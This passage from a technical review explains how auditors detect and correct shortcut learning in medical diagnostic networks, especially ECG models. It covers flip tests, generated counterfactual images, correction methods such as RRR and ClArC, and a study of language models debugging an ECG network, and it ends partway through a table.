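For the basic test, the auditor copies each recording, adds the artefact to the copy or removes it, and runs both versions through the network. The result is the share of decisions that change:

flip rate = recordings whose decision changes ÷ recordings tested.

In the flip test, both versions of a recording come from the same patient and contain the same heartbeats, so only the edit can explain a change in the output. Comparing ward recordings with outpatient recordings would mix the effect of the hum with differences in age and disease.

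The flip rate depends on how close the recordings are to the decision threshold. Suppose hum adds 2 to the log odds of infarction in every ECG. An ECG at −1 moves to 1, so its probability rises from 27% to 73% and the decision flips. An ECG at −5 moves to −3, so its probability rises only from 0.7% to 4.7% and the decision stays the same, although the hum changed the log odds by the same amount. Auditors should also report the average change in log odds. Some recordings are so close to the threshold that almost any edit flips them, so the test also needs a comparison edit of similar size, such as random noise as strong as the hum. The random patches in the COVID-19 study served this purpose.

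Adding and removing an artefact can give different answers. Suppose a network flags infarction if it detects either hum or the rounded QRS complex left by a filter, and the ward's recordings have both. Removing the hum from a ward recording doesn't change the decision, because the effect of the filter remains, but adding hum to a clean outpatient recording does. Another network might flag infarction only when hum and a raised ST segment occur together, so adding hum to a healthy ECG doesn't change the decision, but removing it from an infarction ECG does. It is safest to run both tests on recordings from patients with and without the condition.

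Pahde and colleagues added their planted artefacts to every test recording or image. For each dataset, the table gives the false-positive rate for the class that contained the artefact in training. The image results are ranges across three network designs, while the ECG results come from one network.

| Artefact | False positives without it | False positives with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black circle on skin images | 2–4% | 85–88% |
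| Timestamp on endoscopy images | 1–2% | 39–70% |
| Extra brightness on chest X-rays | 7–12% | 58–97% |
| Static noise in ECGs | 0% | 43% |

All four artefacts clearly caused false positives, but the size of the effect varied between networks trained on the same images. The timestamp produced false positives in 39% of cases with VGG16 and 70% with a vision transformer, so testing one network gives little indication of how strongly another relies on the same artefact.

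### Edited recordings that resemble no real one

An edit can also flip a decision for reasons unrelated to the artefact. Delzer and Bender point out that deep networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. They also describe adversarial examples, in which an often barely visible change flips the decision but reveals nothing about the features the network normally uses. After a flip, the auditor therefore still has to show that the network responded to the artefact rather than to some other effect of the edit.

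Careless editing of an ECG easily adds new artefacts. If someone replaces a noisy stretch with a clean one, the voltage may jump at the join, and a network could respond to the jump as if it were a pacemaker spike. The order of processing also matters. Real hum enters the recording before the machine's filter, which weakens it, so adding 50-hertz hum to a recording that has already passed through a 40-hertz filter creates a combination that the machine would rarely produce. It is more realistic to add the hum to an unfiltered recording and then apply the filter.

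Removing a suspected artefact from a recording is usually harder than adding one. A filter that removes 50-hertz hum also removes the part of the QRS complex at that frequency, which may leave its own trace. If the suspected artefact is a filter, the auditor can't restore the detail it removed but can apply the same filter to every recording. If the network associates the filter with infarction, the infarction scores of the previously unfiltered recordings should rise.

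A useful check is to test the same edits on a second network, trained on data in which the artefact is unrelated to the diagnosis. If its decisions flip just as often, the edits are probably damaging the evidence of disease. Another check is to remove the artefact and then put it back, which should return the score to roughly its original value.

### Language models debugging an ECG network

In all these tests, someone has to suspect the right artefact first. In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) examined whether large language models could find the cause themselves and then repair the network. Their convolutional network has 941,189 trainable weights and assigns ECGs from PTB-XL to five broad classes, including infarction. For each of three artefacts, they trained a copy of the network on data in which 98% of the infarction ECGs and 2% of the others contained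 the artefact.

The three artefacts were mains hum, a calibration pulse at the start of the recording, and a low-pass "muscle filter" that removed frequencies above roughly 20 hertz. In the data from an imaginary second hospital, a random half of the ECGs had the artefact, so it no longer predicted infarction. The AUROC for infarction there was only 0.67–0.69, but this is better than chance, so the networks had also learned something about the heart.

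Varam and colleagues kept a network only if the shortcut caused clear harm. The network's AUROC for infarction had to be at least 0.05 below that of a network trained without the shortcut, and the artefact had to change at least 10% of the network's infarction decisions. Removing the artefact from the recordings also had to recover less than 80% of the lost performance. The experiment therefore covers only serious shortcuts that cleaning the input does not fully fix, and it does not show how often they arise.

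The language models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two models with public weights, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The prompt stated that the network did worse at a second hospital, especially on infarction, and that relying on anything that did not come from the heart was a defect. It did not name an artefact or confirm that there was one. Each model received ECGs from the second hospital, with diagnoses for 500 of them, and a programming session containing all the network's weights.

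A model could run the network up to 30 times. A run on the ECGs returned the scores for each recording and, if requested, the activations inside the network. A model could also run the network on artificial signals, so it could add a suspected artefact to a signal and test the effect. It could change some of the network's weights and compare the edited network with the original on the same recordings. The rules banned gradient descent and any other repeated fitting but allowed single-step calculations such as a linear classifier, so a model could have computed a concept direction.

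At the end, each language model submitted a diagnosis and an edited network. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the diagnosis against criteria written in advance, giving one point each for the cause, the recordings affected, evidence that the artefact changed the output, and the shortcut's location in the network. The researchers then measured how many infarction decisions the artefact could still flip in the edited network.

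| | Mains hum | Calibration pulse | Muscle filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions flipped before editing | 81% | 91% | 75% |
| After editing by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| After editing by GLM-5.3 | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| After editing by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0% | 6% | 14% |
| Diagnosis points: Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Diagnosis points: GLM-5.3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
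| Diagnosis points: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 named all three artefacts, while DeepSeek named the hum and the pulse but not the muscle filter. Claude described the filter as leaving frequencies up to 21 hertz intact, halving the signal at 25 hertz and removing everything above 29 hertz. The true values were 20, 25 and 30 hertz. The AUROC for infarction rose to between 0.83 and 0.86 after every repair except DeepSeek's repair of the muscle-filter network, where it reached 0.79.

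A successful repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis behind it is correct. For the muscle filter, DeepSeek never identified a low-pass filter, yet its edit cut the flip rate from 75% to 14%. In another part of the study, the researchers damaged small networks for brain recordings, for example by exchanging their two outputs. Claude and DeepSeek restored nearly all of the lost performance when they could check the accuracy of their edits, but when the faults left the weights looking normal, no model explained them correctly in more than 17% of runs.

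The study included one control, a network with no planted shortcut that did worse at the second hospital because the patients there had more severe conditions. None of the three models reported an artefact that wasn't there. The grader judged Claude's explanation correct and the other two partly correct. This matters because an auditor that always finds a fault is of little use, but a single control cannot establish a false-alarm rate.

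The experiment has other limitations. Each model was run only once per case, so a second run might have given a different result. The same grader judged every diagnosis, and PTB-XL is a public dataset that was probably in the language models' training data. The planted correlation was extreme, and the prompt directed attention to features unrelated to the heart.

None of the edits beat the best conventional method. In the three artefact cases, the best edit's AUROC was 0.007–0.029 lower than that of the best conventional method using the same 500 diagnoses. The conventional methods included further training on ECGs with the artefact removed or added at random, which is possible only if someone already knows the artefact. The language models' main contribution was therefore identifying the shortcut. A developer could take a suspected shortcut from a language model, confirm it with a flip test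 and retrain the network in the usual way.

The diagnosis evidently depended on being able to experiment. When Varam and colleagues gave the language models only the weights of small brain-recording networks and asked which of six tasks each network performed, the best model was right 33% of the time. It did almost as well, at 29%, on control networks that had learned no task.

### Generated counterfactual recordings

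A few lines of code can add hum or a timestamp, but slightly changing the T wave in an ECG or enlarging the heart in an X-ray is harder. For these harder changes, researchers use generative networks, which learn what real recordings look like and can produce altered versions. The auditor can specify the change, or software can search for a small, realistic change that flips the diagnosis. In the second case, the auditor then looks at what the software altered.

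*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor describe the change in words. It combines RoentGen, a network that generates chest X-rays from text, with a publicly available method for editing existing images. It takes a real X-ray and a description such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), and returns an X-ray with that finding and otherwise similar anatomy.

Two radiologists, one still in training, each rated 400 edited X-rays. They judged 93% of the images realistic. The requested finding was visible in 89–99% of cases for six conditions, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for small lung nodules, so the team dropped those two.

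Cooke and colleagues then added conditions to X-rays that had no findings and gave the edited images to several published diagnostic networks. In every network, adding one condition changed the scores for others. Adding fluid in the lungs (oedema), for example, changed the score for a hernia. ElixrB was especially sensitive, with its scores for pneumonia and oedema rising by 58 to 75 percentile points when the team added other conditions. The team conclude that the networks use one disease as a shortcut for another, perhaps because patients with one disease often have others.

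The generator's unintended changes weaken this conclusion. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the X-rays edited to show oedema, and in 35–50% of those edited to show each of the other conditions. Cooke and colleagues consider the combination with oedema medically reasonable, since a failing heart often causes both. But if the heart is larger in the edited image, the network is right to raise its score for an enlarged heart. RoentGen was trained on X-rays of real patients, in whom diseases occur together, so it may reproduce the correlation that the test is meant to break.

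The changes for hernia are harder to explain in this way, because the frequent side effects were an enlarged heart and oedema. Even so, passing an image through a generator can alter fine texture throughout the picture, so a good control is to run the X-ray through the same process without requesting a new finding and subtract any change in the scores. Percentiles can also exaggerate an effect. If most healthy X-rays score between 0.01 and 0.03, a rise of 0.02 can move an image past most of the others without affecting any decision.

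Cooke and colleagues next trained a network on both real and edited X-rays. The table compares its AUROC with that of a published network trained only on real X-rays from the same American collection. Neither network was trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection.

| Condition | American collection: real only | American collection: real and edited | PadChest: real only | PadChest: real and edited |
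|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

Most of the improvements in PadChest were small, and the score for lung masses fell slightly. The networks had different training and test splits, so the older one may have been trained on some of the American test images, which would make the improvements on those images look too small. But RoentGen was trained on a second large collection of X-rays, so the edited images may have helped partly by adding information from more patients.

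The retrained network responded much less to unrelated conditions. However, because each edited X-ray had only one added finding, the network also learned to give other conditions lower scores when one was present. The training data had in effect replaced an artificial positive correlation between conditions with a negative one.

Delzer and Bender used a tool that automatically adjusts an image step by step until the classifier's decision flips, while a generative network keeps the result close to real images. To avoid adversarial examples, the tool follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier. It is also designed to change only one feature per attempt, and a different one each time. If a smile classifier's decision flips when the tool darkens a watermark but leaves the mouth unchanged, the watermark is probably a shortcut.

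An auditor can also split a generated change to an ECG into parts. If *x* is the original recording and *x*′ the generated one, the difference *d* = *x*′ − *x* is itself a signal, which the auditor can separate into, for example, the change inside the heartbeats and the change in the quiet stretches between them. Suppose the whole change lowers the log odds of infarction from 2 to −1, the part inside the heartbeats alone lowers them to 1.8, and the part between the heartbeats alone lowers them to −0.9. The network then depends mainly on something between the heartbeats, where noise is a more likely cause than disease. The COVID-19 study needed hand editing to separate changes in this way, because its generators had changed the lungs and the markers together.

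### Correcting the network as a further test

If suppressing the suspected shortcut inside the network stops the artefact from flipping decisions, this is further evidence that the network relied on the artefact. Accuracy on clean recordings with the shortcut suppressed indicates whether the network can also use valid evidence.

The method Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) continues training with an extra penalty for sensitivity to the artefact's location:

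total loss = usual loss + λ Σᵢ (*m*ᵢ × ∂log *p*/∂*x*ᵢ)².

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 where the artefact lies and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty applies only to gradients on the artefact. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, the shortcut remains, and if it is too large, the network may lose valid features. RRR requires the artefact's location in each recording, so it suits a timestamp in a corner but not a change in brightness or a filter that affects the whole trace.

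The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods use a concept direction instead, fitted from labels that need only record whether the artefact is present. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) retrains the network with the penalty

λ × (*h* · ∇*S*(*a*))²,

where *h* is the artefact's direction, *a* the activations at one layer and *S* the diagnosis score. The penalty is zero if a small step along *h* leaves the score unchanged. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) edits the activations directly and needs no further training:

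*a*′ = *a* − (*h* · *a* − *c*)*h*.

Here *h* has length 1 and *c* is the average of *h* · *a* over clean recordings. After the edit, every recording has the same value along the artefact's direction, so later layers cannot use that direction to tell noisy recordings from clean ones.

P-ClArC can also remove valid information. In the earlier example, neuron A's activation was the height of the R peak plus the noise, and neuron B's was the height alone. Noise changes only A, so the direction is (1, 0). If A averages 2 in clean recordings, P-ClArC sets it to 2 for every recording. A recording with a tall R peak changes from (3, 3) to (2, 3), and one with a small peak from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The network can then no longer use A to distinguish tall peaks from small ones, which affects any diagnosis that depends on A but not one that depends on B. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage".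 A reactive version of P-ClArC limits the damage by changing the activations for only some recordings, such as those that appear to contain the artefact.

The next table gives their ResNet50 results. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy on clean test images and the second is the accuracy after the team added the artefact to all classes.

| Method | Black circle on skin images | Timestamp on endoscopy images | Brightness on chest X-rays |
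|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
| RRR | 84% / 51% | 97% / 82% | not tested |
| RR-ClArC | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |
| P-ClArC | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |

RR-ClArC brought the two accuracies close together for the timestamp and the brightness, with no loss on clean images. P-ClArC also reduced the effect of the artefacts but harmed performance on clean images. In VGG16, it cut accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%, while the reactive version kept it at 84%. Pahde and colleagues add that with direct editing, the network cannot learn to use better evidence in place of the shortcut.

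A large fall in clean accuracy can therefore mean either that the correction damaged valid features or that the network never learned any, as probably happened in the coronary occlusion study. To tell which, a developer could train a new network on recordings in which the artefact is equally common in every class. If the new network performs well, the recordings contain valid evidence that a network can learn.

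RRR worked nearly as well in VGG16 when the team took the artefact's location from concept maps instead of exact masks. With the timestamp present, accuracy was 95% using outlines from the maps and 96% using exact masks. The gap was wider in ResNet50, where accuracy was 76% with the outlines and 82% with exact masks.

Most corrections failed in vision transformers. RR-ClArC reduced the measured sensitivity along each concept direction to zero, but accuracy stayed at 42% on images with the timestamp and rose only from 27% to 31% on images with the black circle. An auditor who checked only the sensitivity would have missed this failure. The networks could still use the artefacts, presumably through information that a single direction in the last layer did not capture.

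The ECG network's accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 96% after every correction. The table shows false positives for hypertrophy when every recording contained the static noise, and the share of LRP relevance in the first second, where the noise was. If relevance were spread evenly over the ten seconds, that share would be 10%.

| Method | False positives with noise | Relevance in the first second |
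|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43% | 48% |
| RRR | 32% | 57% |
| RR-ClArC | 9% | 26% |
| P-ClArC | 2% | 28% |

RRR reduced the false positives, although more of the relevance then fell on the first second of the recording. P-ClArC nearly eliminated the false positives but left more than a quarter of the relevance on that second. The false-positive counts and the relevance maps give different results partly because RRR penalises gradients, whereas LRP divides up the score. Adding the artefact again and counting the errors is a better test of a correction than looking at a new map.

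### Correction when examples are scarce

Pahde and colleagues had thousands of images and reported correction results only for artefacts they had added themselves. Delzer and Bender tested correction under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with only eight training images in each rare combination of class and artefact. They compared the two ClArC methods with three others, including deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of images, and Group DRO, which gives more weight during training to the groups with the largest errors.

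The third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates images that flip the network's decision. An expert then judges whether the diagnosis should change too. If the method has altered only the colour of a tissue image, the expert keeps the original diagnosis, and the image is added to the training data as an example that contradicts the shortcut.

The table gives accuracy on the medical images, averaged over the four combinations of class and confounder. In the first tissue dataset, the hospital was closely tied to both classes. In the second, the healthy images were split evenly between the hospitals. The last dataset contains images of ovarian follicles, which networks tend to classify by size instead of the number of cell layers.

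| Method | Tissue, both classes biased | Tissue, one class biased | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

The nine datasets also included artificial images and photographs of faces, and CFKD did best on six of them. But the "expert" in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images that the biased network had already memorised. Neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC improved the network for the second tissue dataset.

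These results also depend on someone knowing which images contain the artefact. When Delzer and Bender used labels from SpRAy instead, they obtained usable ones for only five of the nine datasets. On follicles, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is lower than the accuracy without correction.

Choosing the settings was also unreliable, because most validation sets had only two images in each rare group. Classifying one more of these images correctly raises its group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5, so a developer could easily choose a poor correction by chance.

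Of the methods in the comparison, only CFKD can work if the artefact matches the diagnosis perfectly, as the room did in the coronary occlusion study. Group DRO and DFR need examples of every combination of artefact and diagnosis, and the ClArC methods need at least one class that has recordings both with and without the artefact. CFKD would have to generate theatre-like ECGs without a blocked artery, and an expert would have to recognise that no artery was blocked.

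### Training with a known confounder

A developer who knows the confounder before training has simpler options. Müller and Berens compared several of them on chest X-rays and on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina. In the X-rays, the diagnosis was pleural effusion and the confounder was sex. In the eye scans, the diagnosis was drusen, a type of deposit, and the confounder was a filter that removed a narrow band of spatial frequencies, much like a filter setting on an ECG machine. The confounder matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images.

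Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations more often, so that the confounder no longer predicts the diagnosis during training. Disentanglement splits the network's final activations into two parts, *z*₁ for the diagnosis and *z*₂ for the confounder, and penalises any statistical dependence between them:

total loss = classification loss + λ × dependence(*z*₁, *z*₂).

One measure of dependence is distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent.

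Müller and Berens tested the networks on images in which the confounder was unrelated to the diagnosis, and on an "inverted" set in which 95% of the images had combinations of confounder and diagnosis that were rare in training. The inverted set works like a flip test for a whole dataset. When the confounder occurs naturally, the test needs no edited recordings, so unrealistic edits cannot distort the result. The last two columns show how accurately a simple classifier could still predict the confounder from *z*₁, where 50% is ideal.

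| Method | Effusion: unrelated / inverted AUROC | Drusen: unrelated / inverted AUROC | Sex predicted from *z*₁ | Filter predicted from *z*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.74 | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 67% | 80% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 76% | 77% |
| Both | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 54% | 55% |

On the inverted X-rays, ordinary training gave an AUROC below chance. Rebalancing alone solved most of this problem, and adding distance correlation improved the AUROC by only 0.01. The combination helped more with the filtered eye scans, where it raised the AUROC on the inverted set from 0.90 to 0.98 and made results much more consistent between training runs. Another method, which estimates mutual information, did about as well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays instead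 of three.

The original eye-scan test set would have revealed none of this because it contained no filtered images. Every method scored 0.98 or 0.99 on it. After rebalancing, the diagnosis depended much less on the filter, but the filter was still easy to detect in *z*₁, which is another case of a network containing information about an artefact without relying on it heavily.

Müller and Berens controlled one known confounder at a time, and they warn that a network may learn another shortcut when the first is removed. In the coronary occlusion study, for example, removing electrical noise from the recordings would have left any differences in pulse or electrode position between the rooms. A retrained network could have learned those differences instead, and a flip test with noise alone would not have detected the problem.

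## Device, hospital and patient traits that leave no visible mark

Auditors can add or remove an artefact only after someone suspects it. Some artefacts go unsuspected because they affect the whole recording. For example, a machine's filter alters every heartbeat in every lead. Networks can also predict a patient's sex from an ECG, although cardiologists cannot point to the part of the trace that reveals it. A network that relies on such a feature may produce an ordinary attribution map, so auditors also need tests that do not depend on finding a suspicious region.

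### Predicting the diagnosis without the ECG

If a hospital records its sickest patients on one machine, the machine's name alone predicts the diagnosis. To check for this before training any network, an auditor can train a simple model to predict the diagnosis from only the metadata, the information stored alongside the ECG. An AUROC well above 0.5 means the dataset contains a shortcut.

In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) tested whether details of the ECG machine alone could predict infarction. They used data from 44,370 emergency visits for chest pain at eight Swedish hospitals. Just under 6% of the visits led to a diagnosis of infarction within 30 days. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was trained on the machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. Its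 AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance, whereas their best network reached 0.85 from the ECG. Device details have been predictive in other datasets. *ShortKit-ML*, which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, cites earlier work in which the model of scanner strongly predicted hip fractures.

The test covers only traits that the hospital recorded. In the coronary occlusion study, it would have given a perfect score if the metadata had included the room, but otherwise might have found nothing. A high score also needs further investigation. A specialist heart centre sees more infarctions than other hospitals, so location could predict infarction in the data even if the network ignored location.

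Nyström and colleagues also tested whether their network was relying on age and sex. They had first trained it to predict age from about 840,000 ECGs of other patients, then retrained it to predict infarction. For one network design, this pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.852. The network might only have learned to estimate age, which the doctor already knows, so the team combined its prediction with age and sex in a logistic regression. Its AUROC was 0.814 without pretraining and 0.850 with it.

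Nyström and colleagues' conclusion that age and sex do not appear to be shortcuts is stronger than their figures support. Adding age and sex as inputs reduced the advantage of the extra stage from 0.059 to 0.036, so more than a third of it may have come from these two traits. The addition helped only the network without the extra stage, which suggests that the other network was already extracting both traits from the ECG.

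### Identifying where a recording came from

A recording's signal may contain information about its source even if the metadata are incomplete. Researchers test this by training a network to identify the source of each recording.

Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff (2026, *Biomedical Signal Processing and Control*) trained a convolutional network to identify which cohort an ECG came from, using 70,075 twelve-lead ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank, a large British health study. In five-fold cross-validation, the network identified the correct cohort for 93.4% of the ECGs. Its F1 score, which is less affected by unequal cohort sizes, was only 77.1%, so it probably recognised the smaller cohorts less reliably. The researchers could not trace the network's success to the ECG device, the software, or the patients' sex, age or other illnesses. An audit limited to those factors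 would have missed whatever the network detected.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) had a similar result in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, using 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. Given the ECG, age and sex, their network identified the source with 96.9% accuracy. Always choosing the largest source would have scored 42.4%. Some of the clues came from the patients and how doctors had labelled them, since a network given only the diagnoses scored 62.5%. Recording length may have been another clue, because the range of lengths differed between sources and the team padded recordings shorter than about 16 seconds with zeros.

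When a study pools several cohorts, a recognisable source does not always cause bias. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues compared sex, which is easy to predict from an ECG, with diabetes, which is difficult. They also compared outcomes spread evenly across the cohorts with outcomes spread unevenly. Bias arose only when the outcome was both difficult to predict and unevenly spread. Knowing the cohort does not help to predict diabetes if every cohort has the same rate of it. It also adds little when the outcome is easy to predict from the ECG, as with sex, which the networks of Nyström and colleagues identified with an AUROC of 0.96.

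Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues recommend that anyone pooling cohorts first train a baseline network to separate them. They also report that researchers can obtain the strength of the bias directly and use it to estimate unbiased results. A simple calculation, separate from theirs, illustrates how large the bias can be. Suppose that two cohorts have 10,000 people each, and that 20% of the first and 5% of the second have diabetes. The first cohort then contains 80% of the people with diabetes (2,000 of 2,500) and 46% of those without it (8,000 of 17,500). A network that recognises the cohort and nothing else ranks everyone in the first above everyone in the second. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

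0.80 × 0.54 + ½ × (0.80 × 0.46 + 0.20 × 0.54) = 0.67.

A network that scored 0.70 after training on the pooled data might have learned very little about diabetes. Scoring it separately within each cohort removes the advantage it gains from telling the cohorts apart, and the network in the example would drop to 0.5. That network has still learned from biased data, and one trained on cohorts with equal rates of diabetes might do better.

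### Two machines of the same model

Using the same model of machine everywhere did not solve the problem in photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique in which laser pulses make tissue emit sound and a computer turns the sound into an image. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four devices of one commercial model. They found differences in laser energy, sensor noise and the membrane covering the probe, as well as broken sensors and ring-shaped noise in one device.

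The team then trained networks on calf images of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. All the images came from two of the devices. A network identified which device had produced an image with an AUROC of 1.0, even after the team had corrected the known defects. It still scored 0.98 from a patch three millimetres square, about 1% of the image, using all six wavelengths of light, and 0.74 using one. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77 from the full image. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues found bias for this kind of difficult outcome.

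To create shortcuts of different strengths, the researchers varied the correlation φ between device and disease in the training data. If the study has equal numbers of ill and healthy people, and equal numbers on each device, then

φ = share of ill people imaged on device A − share of healthy people imaged on device A.

A φ of 0.5 means that device A imaged 75% of the ill people and 25% of the healthy ones. Networks trained on images with this correlation between device and illness did well as long as the correlation in the test images was at least as strong. Their AUROC fell steadily as the correlation weakened or reversed. They tended to classify people as ill or healthy according to which device had produced the image.

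Bias appeared even at a correlation strength of 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 62.5% to 37.5%. Two hospitals that treat different mixes of patients could easily differ by that much. At a strength of 1, the networks' decisions depended entirely on the device. Networks trained without the correlation treated the two devices about equally, although their early layers still contained information about the device.

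As the shortcut grew stronger, the highest scores in the averaged Grad-CAM maps moved from the middle of the tissue towards noisy areas deep in the tissue and above the skin. But the researchers had an unbiased network for comparison and knew where each device's noise lay, and an auditor of a finished network usually has neither advantage. A map centred on tissue also does not rule out the shortcut, since a tiny patch of tissue can be enough to identify the device.

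The two devices were different versions of the same model, one with the European CE mark and one without, so two identical machines might differ less. But even a single machine can produce a shortcut, because sensors wear out and manufacturers update software. If a study images its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, these changes will coincide with the diagnosis.

ECG researchers face the same problem when they correct for differences between machines. *Electrocardiogram-based mortality prediction in patients with COVID-19 using machine learning* normalised the recordings hospital by hospital, partly because the machines had different filter settings. The photoacoustic results suggest checking such corrections by training a network to identify the hospital from the corrected recordings. If the network succeeds, the recordings still contain information that a model could use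 to tell the hospitals apart.

### Testing on hospitals left out of training

If a network can identify which hospital a recording came from, a shortcut is available. Leave-source-out cross-validation tests whether the network's performance depends on familiar hospitals. Each fold consists of the recordings from one hospital, so the network is always tested on a hospital that was withheld from training. Ordinary cross-validation does not test this, because its random folds contain recordings from every hospital.

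Leinonen and colleagues measured how well the two methods predict performance at a new hospital. They used four of their five sources to estimate a model's AUROC by each method, then tested the model on the fifth. They repeated this so that each source was the test source once. The table gives the average error of the estimates, with the standard deviation in brackets. A positive error means the estimate was too optimistic. The AUROC is the average over all diagnoses.

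| Model | Random folds | Leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | +0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer | +0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | +0.001 (0.045) |
| Boosted decision trees | +0.068 (0.033) | +0.004 (0.026) |

Random folds gave estimates that were too high for all four models. The leave-source-out errors were close to zero on average, but they varied widely for the convolutional network, so an estimate could be far off for any one hospital. For the transformer, the typical error size hardly improved. Its leave-source-out estimates were somewhat too low, as expected, because each trial model is trained on one fewer source than the final model.

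A model may score lower at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. The five sources also differed in their patients and in how doctors had labelled the ECGs. One source used a different coding system, and Leinonen and colleagues had to estimate which of its abnormal ECGs had a normal sinus rhythm. A good score can also be misleading if some patients visited both the training and test hospitals. *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms* describes a leave-one-hospital-out test that excluded such patients.

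Some models transfer well. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* reports that a heart-failure model developed on two cohort studies was almost as accurate on ordinary hospital records, even though the patients differed considerably. But few researchers in that field check whether their models transfer. The review *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram-based prediction of heart failure* found external validation cohorts in only two of the studies it included.

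### How detectable are patient traits?

The choice of controls can link a patient trait to the diagnosis. *Single-lead electrocardiogram Artificial Intelligence model with risk factors detects atrial fibrillation* describes a network trained to detect signs of atrial fibrillation while the heart rhythm is normal. When the researchers used a selection method from earlier studies, the people without atrial fibrillation were on average 13.3 years younger than those with it. The larger networks of Nyström and colleagues estimated age from an ECG with an average error of under seven years, so a network could have separated the two groups fairly well by age alone. To prevent this, the researchers matched the groups by age and sex.

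A trait can also seem detectable because it is associated with other traits. In the heart ultrasound study described earlier, networks trained at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, separated White patients from others with an AUROC of only 0.59, or 0.57 after the researchers matched the groups by sex. Making either age or sex unbalanced between the groups raised the AUROC to about 0.85. Making race unbalanced, however, barely changed how well networks predicted age or sex.

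The researchers also predicted race from patients' other illnesses alone, with an AUROC of 0.62, so differences in health could account for the weak result from the ultrasound videos. Race was more detectable at Stanford, where a network scored 0.71 to 0.74 on patients from the same hospital and 0.63 to 0.71 on patients in Los Angeles. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes most of the ability to predict race to confounders. The experiments show that confounders can produce such scores, but not that they fully explain the Stanford results.

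These networks were trained to predict race. A diagnostic network might contain the same information without using it, so finding the trait inside the network does not show that the network uses it as a shortcut.

### Changing how strongly a network encodes a trait

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) proposed a more direct test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They train many versions of a diagnostic network that contain different amounts of information about a trait, and check whether fairness changes with the amount. They define a shortcut as an effect of the trait that makes the network less fair without considerably improving its performance. Under this definition, using a trait that is genuinely related to disease, such as age, is not necessarily a shortcut.

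Their main example was pleural effusion on chest X-rays, with age as the trait. The network has shared layers that feed two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for age. During training, the shared layers follow the combined gradient

∇(diagnosis loss) + λ∇(age loss).

A positive λ makes the shared layers keep more information about age, and a negative λ makes them discard it. At λ = 0, the network learns only the diagnosis. The team trained five networks for each of 25 values of λ, 125 in total.

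To measure how strongly a network encoded age, the researchers froze its shared layers and trained a new output to predict age from them. A large error means weak encoding. The ordinary effusion networks had an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age. To measure unfairness, the researchers calculated how much the rates of correct and false alarms changed with the patient's age.

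The researchers then removed some X-rays from the training data to widen or narrow the age difference between patients with and without effusion. A negative correlation in the last column of the table means that networks that encoded age more weakly were fairer, which is the sign of a shortcut.

| Training data | Average age difference | AUROC for effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
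|---|---|---|---|
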